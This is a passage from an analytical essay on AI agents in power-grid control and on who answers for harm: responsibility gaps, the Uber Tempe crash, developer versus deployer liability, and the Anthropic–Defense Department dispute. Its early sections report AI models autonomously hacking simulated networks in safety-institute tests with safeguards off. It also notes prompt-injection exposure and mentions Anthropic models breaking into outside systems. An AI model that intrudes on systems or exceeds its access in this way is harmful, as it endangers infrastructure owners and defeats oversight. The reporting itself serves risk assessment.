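Keeping AI away from infrastructure also has drawbacks, including slower response. EIN Presswire's *NERC's rare Level 3 alert highlights growing operational strain* (2026) describes incidents in which large computing loads, such as data centres, suddenly dropped off the grid and left operators little chance to react. In May, NERC ordered grid companies to act on the risk. AI might help by forecasting such events or sorting the alarms that follow. Operators who work without AI will also keep making errors that it could have caught.

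An agent's good record can mislead a company that is weighing its benefits against the risk of a disaster. Suppose an agent prevents ten small outages a year, each affecting 1,000 customers for an hour, which saves 10,000 customer-hours a year. Suppose it also adds a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a blackout that leaves two million customers without power for a day. Such a blackout would mean 48 million customer-hours without power, or an average of 48,000 a year. That is nearly five times the saving, even though the agent would look like a success in 999 years out of 1,000.

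If a safe envelope cut the chance of the blackout to 1 in 10,000 a year, the average loss of service would fall to 4,800 customer-hours a year and the agent would be worth having. No realistic test could distinguish these two cases, so the company has to rely on the design of the envelope and on its engineers' confidence that they have included the right limits.

The newest reason for connecting hard-to-predict AI to critical infrastructure is defence against attackers who use AI. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test of OpenAI's models against Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.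 The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start, so an attack on a real company would be harder.

Zero Energy simulates an office network rather than a control room, but AI has also attacked simulated industrial equipment. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the institute's industrial-control exercise, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 tries. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations after the Zero Energy result to reassess their resilience now.

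These results are a strong reason to use AI in defence, because human defenders may be too slow against an attacker that works all night for $50. They do little to justify giving AI control of breakers, since a defensive model can look for weaknesses in the company's software and watch copies of its network traffic without controlling them. CISA and its partners list AI defence among the uses for levels 4 and 5. The results also strengthen the premise about attackers, because if intruders can take over an office network this cheaply, any route from that network to the breakers is more dangerous than it was a year ago.

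The four premises make a good case against letting hard-to-predict AI act freely on a transmission grid, but only a weak case against letting it work on copied data. Letting it give advice, or act after approval, is reasonable where operators have separate information and enough time. Letting it act within a safe envelope may be justified for equipment with measurable limits and a safe state, and a company that wants to allow this should have to show that its equipment meets those conditions.

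### Using AI to write the controller instead

A company can also use AI only before the system goes into service. The AI writes an ordinary program with fixed rules, together with a mathematical proof that the program meets a written specification. A small, separate program then checks the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a language model makes things up while writing such a proof, because the checker rejects any invalid step. The AI's unpredictability then adds computing time but does not affect how the breakers operate.

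A proof can also cover more cases than anyone could test. A grid with 300 breakers has too many possible arrangements to try each one, but a proof could establish that in every arrangement, the interlock would block any command that leaves a listed hospital without power.

Until recently, such proofs took experts years to write. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude produced them for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs establish that programs using the libraries in 239 specified ways will not crash on any input under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one type of computer. This is much stronger than testing, but it doesn't rule out other errors, such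 as opening the wrong breaker.

The hard part is now specifying what the program should do. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, give the example of a program meant to return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the answer not be negative, a program that always returns 0 passes, even for the list 5, 3, 7. They also had Claude Opus 4.7 write programs for simple coding tasks using another group's method. On one set of tasks, the checker accepted 99.1% of the programs, but about 95% of the accepted programs contained no statement of what the result should be. Their own method required such a statement every time, but 11% to 15% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests.

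Most of those tasks were far simpler than grid control, and a person already knew the right answer. The grid company would have to decide which customers its interlock must protect and how long each can go without power. A safe envelope needs the same limits. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), whose company sells verification, likewise think that specification and modelling have become the bottleneck as proofs get easier to produce. A proof would also not have corrected the stale maintenance record, so even a perfectly verified interlock that relied on that record would have cut off the hospital.

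The bug behind the 2003 blackout shows that it matters which property is proved. It was a race condition, which needs two processes running at once. Anthropic's proofs concern programs that do one thing at a time, so proofs of this kind could have left the bug in place. Other methods can find such bugs. Tolmach and Klaus describe an Anthropic engineer who had Claude Opus 5.5 restate a program in mathematical form and got 16 sets of fixes for bugs and race conditions from a couple of short prompts. A utility could use AI this way on its existing alarm software without connecting a model to the grid.

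## Kinds of responsibility and the claim that AI leaves a gap

No combination of interlocks, proofs and attentive operators will prevent every accident, so people also need a way to decide who should answer for the ones that happen. "Responsible" has several meanings, and the parties to a dispute often use different ones.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated these meanings in 1968 with the story of a sea captain who drinks through a voyage and loses his ship. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety, because that was his job. He was responsible for the loss, because he caused it. Doctors find him responsible for his actions, meaning that he is sane, and the courts then hold him responsible and make him answer for the deaths. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, list them, Hart's senses are role, causal, capacity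 and liability responsibility. For accidents with machines, it helps to split liability into blame and compensation, and to treat capacity as a condition for blame. That gives four kinds:

- Causing a harm means helping to bring it about. A storm or a jammed valve can do this as well as a person.
- Having a duty to prevent a harm comes from a job, a contract or a law, and exists before anything goes wrong.
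- Deserving blame means having acted wrongly without a good excuse.
- Owing compensation means having to pay the victims, sometimes without having done anything wrong.

On the night the hospital lost its supply, these kinds of responsibility could fall on four different parties. The agent's command caused the outage. The grid company's maintenance office had a duty to keep the cable record up to date. If a manager had read three complaints about stale records and put off the fix to save money, she would deserve much of the blame, even though she was asleep at home when the breaker opened. The company might owe the patients compensation even if no manager had been careless. If the operator approved the command, she helped cause the harm but may deserve no blame, because her screen showed the same wrong record.

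### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from how people usually assign responsibility for machines. A machine's manual gives the user control by telling her what the machine will do. The user is responsible for what happens while the machine works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does something else. For example, someone who burns down a house with an ordinary candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, its maker is at fault.

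A machine that keeps learning while in use disrupts this arrangement, because nobody can write such a manual for it. Matthias imagines lifts in an office tower that adapt to the building's traffic. They leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The maker could not have predicted this, because the lifts had changed their own settings since leaving the factory. They learn by trial and error, so even a better programmer would not have removed every error.

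Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, for reasons of its own. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could choose wrong targets, and the aircraft has since learned from experience. The commander sent it into battle but did not determine what it did there. Sparrow also argues that the machine can't be blamed, because blame makes sense only where punishment does, and only something that can suffer can be punished. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too young to bear the blame.

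The shared argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what led to it and could foresee it.
2. Nobody has enough control or foresight over what a learning system does.
3. The system itself cannot deserve blame.
4. So nobody deserves blame when a learning system does harm.

Calling this a gap also assumes that somebody ought to answer for what happened. The survey article *Responsibility Gaps* defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility we can assign under leading theories and how much our strong intuitions suggest we should assign. A lightning strike leaves no gap because nobody expects to find a person responsible for it.

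Matthias thinks that giving up learning machines is unrealistic, so morality and law will have to adapt. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

### Control over the decision to deploy

The premise about control leaves out the decision to use the system at all. The grid company cannot predict which of its agent's steps will be wrong, but once tests have established the agent's error rate, the company can predict roughly how many mistakes to expect in a shift. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they cannot rule out an error. That is true, but people deserve blame for taking bad risks even when they cannot foresee the details, as a drunk driver does even though he does not know whom he will hit.

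*It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, a 2025 paper on medical AI, reports a version of this reply, which is that doctors should weigh a system's opacity when deciding whether to use it. The paper adds that doctors often cannot explain their own unaided judgements either, and patients still hold them to account.

Sparrow concedes much of this. He accepts that a merely unpredictable weapon may be like long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the shelling is responsible for shells that land off target. His argument applies only to a machine that chooses its own targets in some stronger sense, and he leaves open whether any weapon does. An agent that opens the wrong breaker because of an outdated record seems much closer to the artillery case than to such a machine.

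*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that AI agents create a responsibility gap because users, developers and deployers all lack complete control of an agent's behaviour, which makes it hard to blame one individual. But blame does not require complete control. A driver cannot control black ice but can still deserve blame for speeding in winter. And even if it is hard to blame one individual, several people may share the blame.

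However, the decision to deploy is not always blameworthy. Suppose the grid company tested its agent thoroughly, fitted an interlock and kept good records, but a rare combination of faults still cut off the hospital. Patients would have been harmed although nobody did anything wrong. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller find this acceptable. Bridges sometimes collapse although everyone took reasonable care, and society tolerates that if the risk was as low as technology allowed and nobody's safety was neglected. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) calls people who think existing institutions can absorb the remaining uncertainty in this way "deflationists".

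Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that people disagree about what reasonable care means for AI, whereas engineers know what it means for a bridge. They are right for now, but this kind of gap could shrink as industries settle on standards, so it is not a permanent result of machines that learn.

### Blaming an organisation

Sometimes no individual did anything seriously wrong. A crew forgot to report a cable, a clerk entered reports only once a day, and an engineer assumed that the records were current. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, which is older than AI. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that assigning responsibility among AI agents is the same challenge as assigning it within a corporation or an aircraft's flight system, and suggests looking for negligent policies. Each person's slip on the grid was small, but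 the company could deserve blame for its careless policy of letting an agent act immediately on records that could be a day old.

A company cannot suffer, so by Sparrow's test it cannot deserve blame any more than a robot can. Yet people blame companies and courts convict them, and this isn't obviously a mistake. A company can understand a criticism through its staff, change its policies and lose money. Either Sparrow's test is too strict, or blaming a company is shorthand for blaming the people who run it.

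According to *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* (2025), the philosopher Christian List suggests that AI systems could themselves bear responsibility, as organisations do. Holding the agent responsible would do little for the hospital's patients, because the agent has no money and the company would decide on any change to it.

The premise that nobody has control is more convincing when no company can be identified. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes agents that keep running after their owner has died, or whose owners hide behind anonymous shell companies. According to the paper, the problem is worst when a fragile network depends on such an agent. A regulated utility is easy to find, which is a good reason to let only identifiable organisations connect agents to a grid.

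### Several gaps, no gap, or too many people to hold responsible

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that "the" responsibility gap is really four problems with different causes. Applied to the grid company, they might look like this:

| Gap | What is missing | On the grid | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who fairly deserves blame | Every party has a good excuse | Agreed standards of care |
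| Moral accountability | People who can explain their decisions to others | The operator cannot tell a patient why she followed the agent | Logs of what the agent read and did |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain itself to citizens | A city-owned utility says the software is its supplier's secret | Contracts that require disclosure |
| Active responsibility | People who know it is their job to prevent harm, and can do it | The integrator and the utility each assume the other checks the records | Duties assigned in advance, with training |

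A remedy for one gap can leave the others open. After a power outage, a patient might have her bills paid by a compensation fund without learning why the power went out, or use a tool that explains the agent's choices and still have the bills to pay. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call it "solutionism" to expect a new technical or legal tool to fix everything. They propose designing for meaningful human control, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven defined it in 2018.

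Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that there is a gap. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the reasoning. If responsibility for the harm traces back to people, they can answer for it. If it does not, and blaming a machine makes no sense, then the demand for a culprit is misplaced. This second step seems too quick. A company chooses its agent and profits from it, so the harm is not like a lightning strike. If companies could arrange their work so that nobody met the conditions for blame, victims would have good reason to object.

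Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that the problem is too many responsible people, not too few. Kiener starts with a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of him to call it bad luck and drive off. He owes the parents an acknowledgement and an account of what happened. Kiener holds that anyone who helped cause a harm they had a duty to guard against must answer for it in this sense, even if they were not at fault. After a crash by a self-driving car, that could include engineers, testers, interface designers, regulators and the car's user. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* (2025) describes how engineers often respond that they only build the technology, and users that they only use it as intended.

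Someone can owe an explanation without deserving blame, so Kiener's argument leaves the culpability gap partly open. He replies that blame may be unnecessary unless the explanations reveal a fault. He also admits that calling everyone to account is impossible in practice and that picking out a few people would be arbitrary.

One way to avoid an arbitrary choice is for somebody to volunteer. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. The grid company's chief executive could sign such a promise. She would then probably ask harder questions before connecting the agent, though signing would not make her guilty of something she could not have foreseen.

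Danaher thinks that some responsibility gaps are welcome. In a tragic choice, moral duties conflict and every option involves doing some wrong, as when a doctor has one ventilator and two patients. Whoever decides may suffer guilt and unfair punishment for a choice that had no right answer. Handing the choice to a machine spares people that burden, but only if nobody then insists on finding a person to blame. Deciding which district loses power in a shortage could be such a case. Cutting off the hospital because of an outdated record was not a tragic choice, because nobody weighed one duty against another. Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices and to systems that people have good reason to trust, and he wants open discussion before anyone delegates. Even then, people have to tell the machine what to prioritize, so they still bear part of the burden.

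In practice, people do find someone to hold responsible. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which judgements of causality and blame depended on who intended the harm, whether they were human or AI, and how much autonomy they had. It concludes that the results run counter to the idea that people who deploy autonomous AI may no longer be held responsible. But the experiments show only how people assign responsibility, which they can do unfairly.

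### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, protecting the system and its makers. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. As Danaher explains the idea, blame falls unfairly on the users, who typically had no say in how the technology was designed or run, instead of on those who own and control it.

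The best-known test case is the first pedestrian death in a crash with a self-driving test car. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

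The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away and travelling at 45 miles per hour. It never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. According to Smart Cities Dive, the software was not programmed for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and it recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. By then the car could not have stopped. Hard braking might still have cut its speed to around 20 to 25 miles per hour, but Uber had designed the system not to brake in an emergency if a crash was unavoidable, and to rely on the driver. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

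Uber had also turned off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them, which the NTSB said "removed a layer of safety redundancy". Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut safety drivers to one per car, and the unit running the tests had no formal safety plan, according to Fortune (2019). The NTSB found that Uber supervised its drivers poorly and did too little about automation complacency, the loss of attention that comes from watching a machine that usually works.

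Video from inside the car showed that Vasquez looked down for a long stretch and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 60 metres to stop from that speed, though at night Vasquez might not have seen Herzberg as early as the sensors did. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's failings, Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages.

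Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers said at the hearing that she had been looking at a work messaging program, and that a crash was only a matter of time once Uber left her alone in the car. The prosecutor answered that her one job was to keep her eyes on the road. Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*.

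Tempe fits Elish's idea only in part. Vasquez could have stopped the car and had a clear duty to watch the road, so she deserved some blame. But Uber decided that she would work alone, with little supervision and without Volvo's automatic braking. It could have made that braking available, as it did after the crash. It also told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. The decision not to charge Uber does not show that it did nothing wrong, because a criminal conviction requires a high standard of proof. Uber did face other consequences, including a ban on further tests in Arizona. But only Vasquez faced criminal charges, although she had the least control over how Uber ran its tests.

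### Should blame follow power?

The case suggests that blame should depend on real power to prevent harm. A party has that power if it knew enough to do something that would probably have worked and could have done it without an unreasonable burden. A party that fails to use this power deserves blame, and the more power it had, the larger its share. Vasquez could have prevented this crash by watching the road. Uber could have made this crash and many others less likely by keeping the second driver or the Volvo's automatic braking, so both would deserve blame, and Uber would deserve more.

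In the grid case, an operator who had only seconds to act, or whose screen repeated the agent's error, would deserve almost no blame. The managers who let the agent act on unreliable records would deserve a good deal. The developer, which knew nothing about the district, would deserve little unless it had hidden a known defect.

Kiener's dilemma applies here too, because many people usually have some power to prevent an accident. But differences in power give a reason to start with some of them, so the choice is not arbitrary. Kiener allows that it may be appropriate to approach those with more responsibility first.

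The best objection is that a party could escape blame by giving its power away. A company could buy a sealed product, waive its right to inspect it, stop collecting reports of near misses and give an operator a veto she has no time to use. Danaher discusses a related practice, "agency laundering", in which someone uses a machine to hide their part in an outcome. The standard example is Facebook, which cited the complexity of its advertising algorithm when antisemitic ads appeared on its platform, although it controlled the algorithm and earned money from the ads.

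The principle that responsibility depends on power can be repaired by also counting the power that a party gave up or should have kept. Uber then could not excuse itself by pointing out that the Volvo's automatic brakes were off, because Uber had turned them off. A small utility that asked its supplier for an off switch and was refused has a better excuse, though it could still have declined to buy the product. The repaired principle requires a standard for how much control each party ought to keep, which cannot be found by examining who actually had power when an accident happened.

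## Should the developer or the deployer answer for harm?

One way to set a standard for how much control each party should keep is to make whoever could have prevented a harm at reasonable cost pay for it. The debate is mostly about the developer and the deployer. It is mainly about compensation because who pays after an accident affects how careful each party is beforehand.

### The case for the deployer

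The argument that the deployer should pay has five premises:

1. It chooses the task and the setting.
2. It connects the system to the equipment.
3. It can monitor the system in use.
4. It knows the local hazards.
5. It takes the benefit.

The premise about the connection seems the strongest. Only the grid company could have denied the agent access to the hospital's breakers, and without that access the agent's mistake would have been a bad suggestion on a screen. Even a utility that buys a device with built-in AI can ask the supplier what the device contains.

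The premise about local hazards is nearly as good, since no developer could have known which cable fed the hospital. But many hazards are the same everywhere. Any agent that reads maintenance notes, for example, is open to prompt injection, and the developer can find out more easily than the deployer how often such attacks work on its model.

A deployer can choose a suitable setting only if it knows what the model does badly. The developer has tested the model but may withhold unflattering results, or may not know the model's limits either. A small electricity cooperative cannot inspect the training data, and would learn little from the model's billions of parameters even if it could see them. If the developer's sales staff said the model was suitable for control rooms, the developer helped to choose the setting.

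Each deployer can monitor only its own site. Suppose 200 utilities use an agent with a fault that makes it take a dangerous step once in ten years at any one utility. Most would see the fault once or never, and would probably blame bad luck. Across all 200 it happens about 20 times a year, so a developer that collected their reports would notice a pattern within months and could fix the fault for everyone. If that fix costs $1 million and a workaround costs each utility $50,000, the utilities would together spend $10 million to avoid the fault themselves.

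The deployer benefits from the system, but so does the developer, and the deployer may be unable to pay for a disaster. Suppose a cooperative worth $5 million has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a blackout that does $500 million of harm. The expected harm (the harm multiplied by its probability) is $500,000 a year. But the cooperative can't lose more than $5 million, so its own expected loss is only $5,000 a year, and liability gives it no reason to spend more than that on prevention. After a blackout, the victims would get a hundredth of what it owed them. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer could pay more and would want to see precautions before providing cover.

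The five premises are good reasons to give the deployer duties over the connection and local conditions, but much weaker reasons to excuse the developer from responsibility for harm.

### Who can prevent harm most cheaply?

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. That often means making the party that can reduce the harm for the least money, the "cheapest cost avoider", pay for it. The economist Steven Shavell later analysed accidents that both sides can help prevent, where looking for one cheapest avoider can miss the lowest total cost.

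Suppose the grid company's agent would cause an expected $10 million of harm a year if nobody took precautions. The company can monitor the agent, the developer can improve the model, or both can act. All figures are in millions of dollars a year:

| Precautions | Cost | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Deployer monitors | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Developer improves the model | 3 | 5 | 8 |
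| Both | 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |

If only one party could act, it should be the deployer, because 6 is less than 8. But the total is lowest when both act.

Now suppose the law makes the deployer pay for all the harm. The deployer will monitor the system, because that lowers its costs from 10 to 6. A better model would cut the remaining harm from 4 to 0.5. That improvement is worth 3.5 to the deployer and costs the developer 3, so if the deployer could see the improvement, it would pay for it and the total would fall to 5.5. However, developers usually keep their training data and methods secret, so a developer could take the money, do nothing and blame later accidents on bad luck. The deployer expects this and refuses to pay extra, and the total stays at 6.

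If the developer has to pay for everything, it improves the model, because 3 + 5 is less than 10. But the deployer then saves nothing by monitoring, so it stops, and the total cost is 8.

In this example, no division of liability into fixed shares would lead the developer to improve the model and the deployer to monitor it. Monitoring an improved model costs the deployer 2 and prevents 4.5 of harm, so the deployer will monitor only if it bears at least 44% of the harm. Improving a monitored model costs the developer 3 and prevents 3.5 of harm, so the developer will make the improvement only if it bears at least 86%. These minimum shares add up to 130%, which is more than the whole harm.

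A duty of care on each party can lead both to take precautions, which fixed shares of liability cannot do here. Suppose the law requires the deployer to monitor and the developer to improve the model, and a party that alone neglects its duty pays for all the harm. A developer that skipped the improvement would save 3 and pay 4. A deployer that skipped the monitoring would save 2 and pay 5. Both therefore meet their duties, and the total cost is 5.5, including 0.5 for the harm that remains. The result is the same whichever party pays for that remaining harm.

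This depends on a court finding out what the developer did. The deployer could not see the developer's effort, but a judge can order the developer to hand over its records after an accident. If the judge discovers a skipped improvement only half the time, the developer expects to pay 2 for skipping it, which is less than the 3 it saves. In this example, the duty works only if courts discover the skipped improvement more than three-quarters of the time, so a law that creates this duty should also require developers to keep records of their tests.

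The example also depends on the assumption that the two precautions together leave only 0.5 of harm. Monitoring alone removes 60% of the harm and improvement alone removes half. If the two worked independently, they would leave 10 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 2, for a total of 7, which is worse than monitoring alone. The lower figure assumes that a better model also makes the remaining errors easier to catch, perhaps by flagging the cases it is unsure about. A better model could instead leave only errors that look right. Engineers would have to measure which happens before anyone could say that both precautions are worth paying for.

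### When checking is worth more than a better model

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, built a fuller economic model of the same problem. It concerns a professional, such as a doctor, who uses an AI tool that sometimes produces confident falsehoods. They call her the "AI operator", but she decides whether to use the tool as well as using it, so she is also the deployer. In the doctor's case, the model works like this:

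1. The AI firm secretly decides how much to spend on making its tool more accurate than a publicly known baseline, and sets a price.
2. The doctor decides whether to buy the tool, which tells her whether surgery is safe for a patient. A sound answer is always correct. A hallucination is correct half the time, by luck, so a tool that gives 80% sound answers is right 90% of the time.
3. She can pay to check the answer. A check exposes some hallucinations and never rejects a sound answer.
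4. She chooses surgery or an established drug. The drug does no harm and earns her nothing extra. Surgery earns her a fee, but if it goes wrong, the harm to the patient is greater than the fee and her reputation suffers as well.

If the doctor is liable, she bears all the consequences of her choices, so she checks the tool's answers exactly when checking is worthwhile. But the firm that makes the tool then spends nothing on accuracy, because buyers cannot see the spending and will not pay more for it. If the firm is liable, it invests in accuracy as long as it expects doctors to use the tool, but a doctor with little reputation at stake then follows every favourable answer without checking.

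Deployer liability can therefore be the better rule only if it leads the doctor to check. If she would not check under either rule, developer liability works at least as well, because it may lead the firm to improve the tool.

De Chiara and colleagues illustrate this with a surgery that earns 4 and goes wrong for 30% of patients, which costs the patient 20 and the doctor's reputation 4. A check costs 0.2 and catches 80% of hallucinations. Putting these numbers into their formulas gives the following results, where the net value is the fees minus all the harm and costs, averaged over every patient:

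| Baseline answers that are correct | Net value, doctor liable | Net value, firm liable | Patients harmed, doctor liable | Patients harmed, firm liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.12 | 0.99 | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| 90% | 2.04 | 2.19 | 0.6% | 1.6% |

The better rule changes when baseline accuracy reaches about 83%. Below that, the doctor's checks are worth more than the firm's investment. As the tool improves, each check still costs 0.2 but finds fewer hallucinations, some of which are correct by luck. Above about 95%, even a liable doctor would stop checking, and only developer liability would still lead to precautions. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the best rule can shift from deployer liability to developer liability as AI improves.

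But "best" here means the highest total value. At 90%, making the firm liable harms almost three times as many patients, and it yields more value only because doctors avoid the cost of checking and perform more successful operations. The model assumes that money can fully compensate for every injury. For a blackout that kills people, lawmakers might well prefer the rule with fewer accidents.

De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the doctor liable unless she checked, in which case the firm pays. This rule works like a duty to check, and it leaves few situations in which plain deployer liability is better. But some doctors would check only to shift liability to the firm. If the tool is so accurate that doctors stop checking, the firm never pays and stops investing. A court would also have to determine whether the doctor really checked, and her own account would be weak evidence.

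A further result is that deployer liability would work best if everyone could observe the tool's accuracy, because buyers would pay more for a better tool and the developer would invest to earn that higher price. Independent testing could therefore partly replace developer liability. Another result is that better human checking can lead the developer to build a less accurate tool, because it expects doctors to catch the errors.

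The model contains no data, and some of its assumptions fit infrastructure badly. It assumes that there is one AI firm and that both sides can always pay in full, but a small utility could not do so after a large blackout. De Chiara and colleagues accept that the best rule would change if one side could not pay, and that regulation in advance might then be necessary. The model deals with one decision at a time, whereas a faulty update can affect many control rooms on the same day. It also assumes that checks catch a fixed share of hallucinations, but people tend to check less carefully as they come to trust a machine. For rare disasters, nobody could measure accuracy well enough to know when to change the rule.

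### Does liability discourage developers from looking for risks?

Imposing a duty of care on developers can backfire. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage leading AI developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their models. This would be especially harmful because the public relies heavily on those companies to discover the risks.

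Liability can give a developer a reason not to look for faults, as some invented figures show. Suppose a model has a fault that will do 10 units of harm, and fixing it costs 6. If the developer finds the fault and does nothing, its own test report will be evidence against it. It would lose in court nine times out of ten and pay 9 on average, so it would fix the fault. If it never looks, the victims might prove carelessness only two times out of ten, and it would pay 2 on average. Not looking therefore saves the developer 4, but it allows 10 units of harm that a fix costing 6 would have prevented.

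Courts can weaken a developer's incentive to stay ignorant of defects by treating a failure to test as carelessness. If victims won eight times out of ten against a developer that never tested, not testing would cost it 8 on average, and it would do better to test. Under strict liability, where victims need not prove carelessness, a developer that didn't fix the defect would pay the full 10 whether or not it knew about it.

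Even strict liability fails if victims never learn that the model caused their loss. If only a third of victims found out, the developer would pay about 3.3, still less than the cost of the fix. A developer that investigated and published its findings would help the other two-thirds to sue. Ramakrishnan thinks that no change to the liability rules can adequately solve the problem, and wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate their models properly.

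Ramakrishnan still defends tort law, the law under which people sue for injuries, and negligence in particular. Negligence is flexible enough for models with many uses, and it gives more weight than strict liability does to the benefits a risky activity brings to other people. Ramakrishnan would add a rule for malfunctions. If a model behaved in a way that closely resembled a crime or an intentional wrong, or that clearly fell short of the safety people can legitimately expect, victims could take their case to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. Developers would also benefit less from having no records.

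There is a good case for keeping liability alongside regulation. Tort law covers new technology before any legislature has acted, and it pays victims, which inspections do not. Lawsuits can also uncover documents that no regulator thought to request. In the model by De Chiara and colleagues, removing liability combines the worst effects of both rules, because the firm has no reason to invest and the doctor checks only to protect her reputation.

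It is unclear how large the effect Ramakrishnan fears would be. Anthropic published its own assessment of the four incidents in which its models broke into outside systems, even though a plaintiff could use it in court. So the current threat of lawsuits does not prevent all disclosure, but a few very large judgments could change that.

### How far may a developer bind a deployer?

Developers also try to limit harm through contracts that forbid certain uses of their models. In 2026 such restrictions led to a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts.

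US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept these two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop them as well. If it refused, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk", which would exclude it from defence work, or use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

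Anthropic refused. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) also wrote that Anthropic had worked proactively to supply its models for defence and intelligence work, and he accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

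The Department held that it must be able to use the model for every lawful purpose. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the armed forces. In a memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a military operation. He added that the company had asked for an approval role in operational decisions, and that one of its leaders had questioned the use of Claude in an actual operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, supports the Department. He argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that one that reserves control over lawful military uses of an essential tool leaves commanders unsure what they can rely on.

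Some of these claims fared poorly in the district court. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Department is running it, or see what the Department asks the model. The restrictions existed only as written terms. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception. The judge described this as an offer to allow exceptions, and found no evidence that the company had sought any other part in operations. The record does not show what the Anthropic executive was worried about, and Amodei had told the Department that the company did not object to that use.

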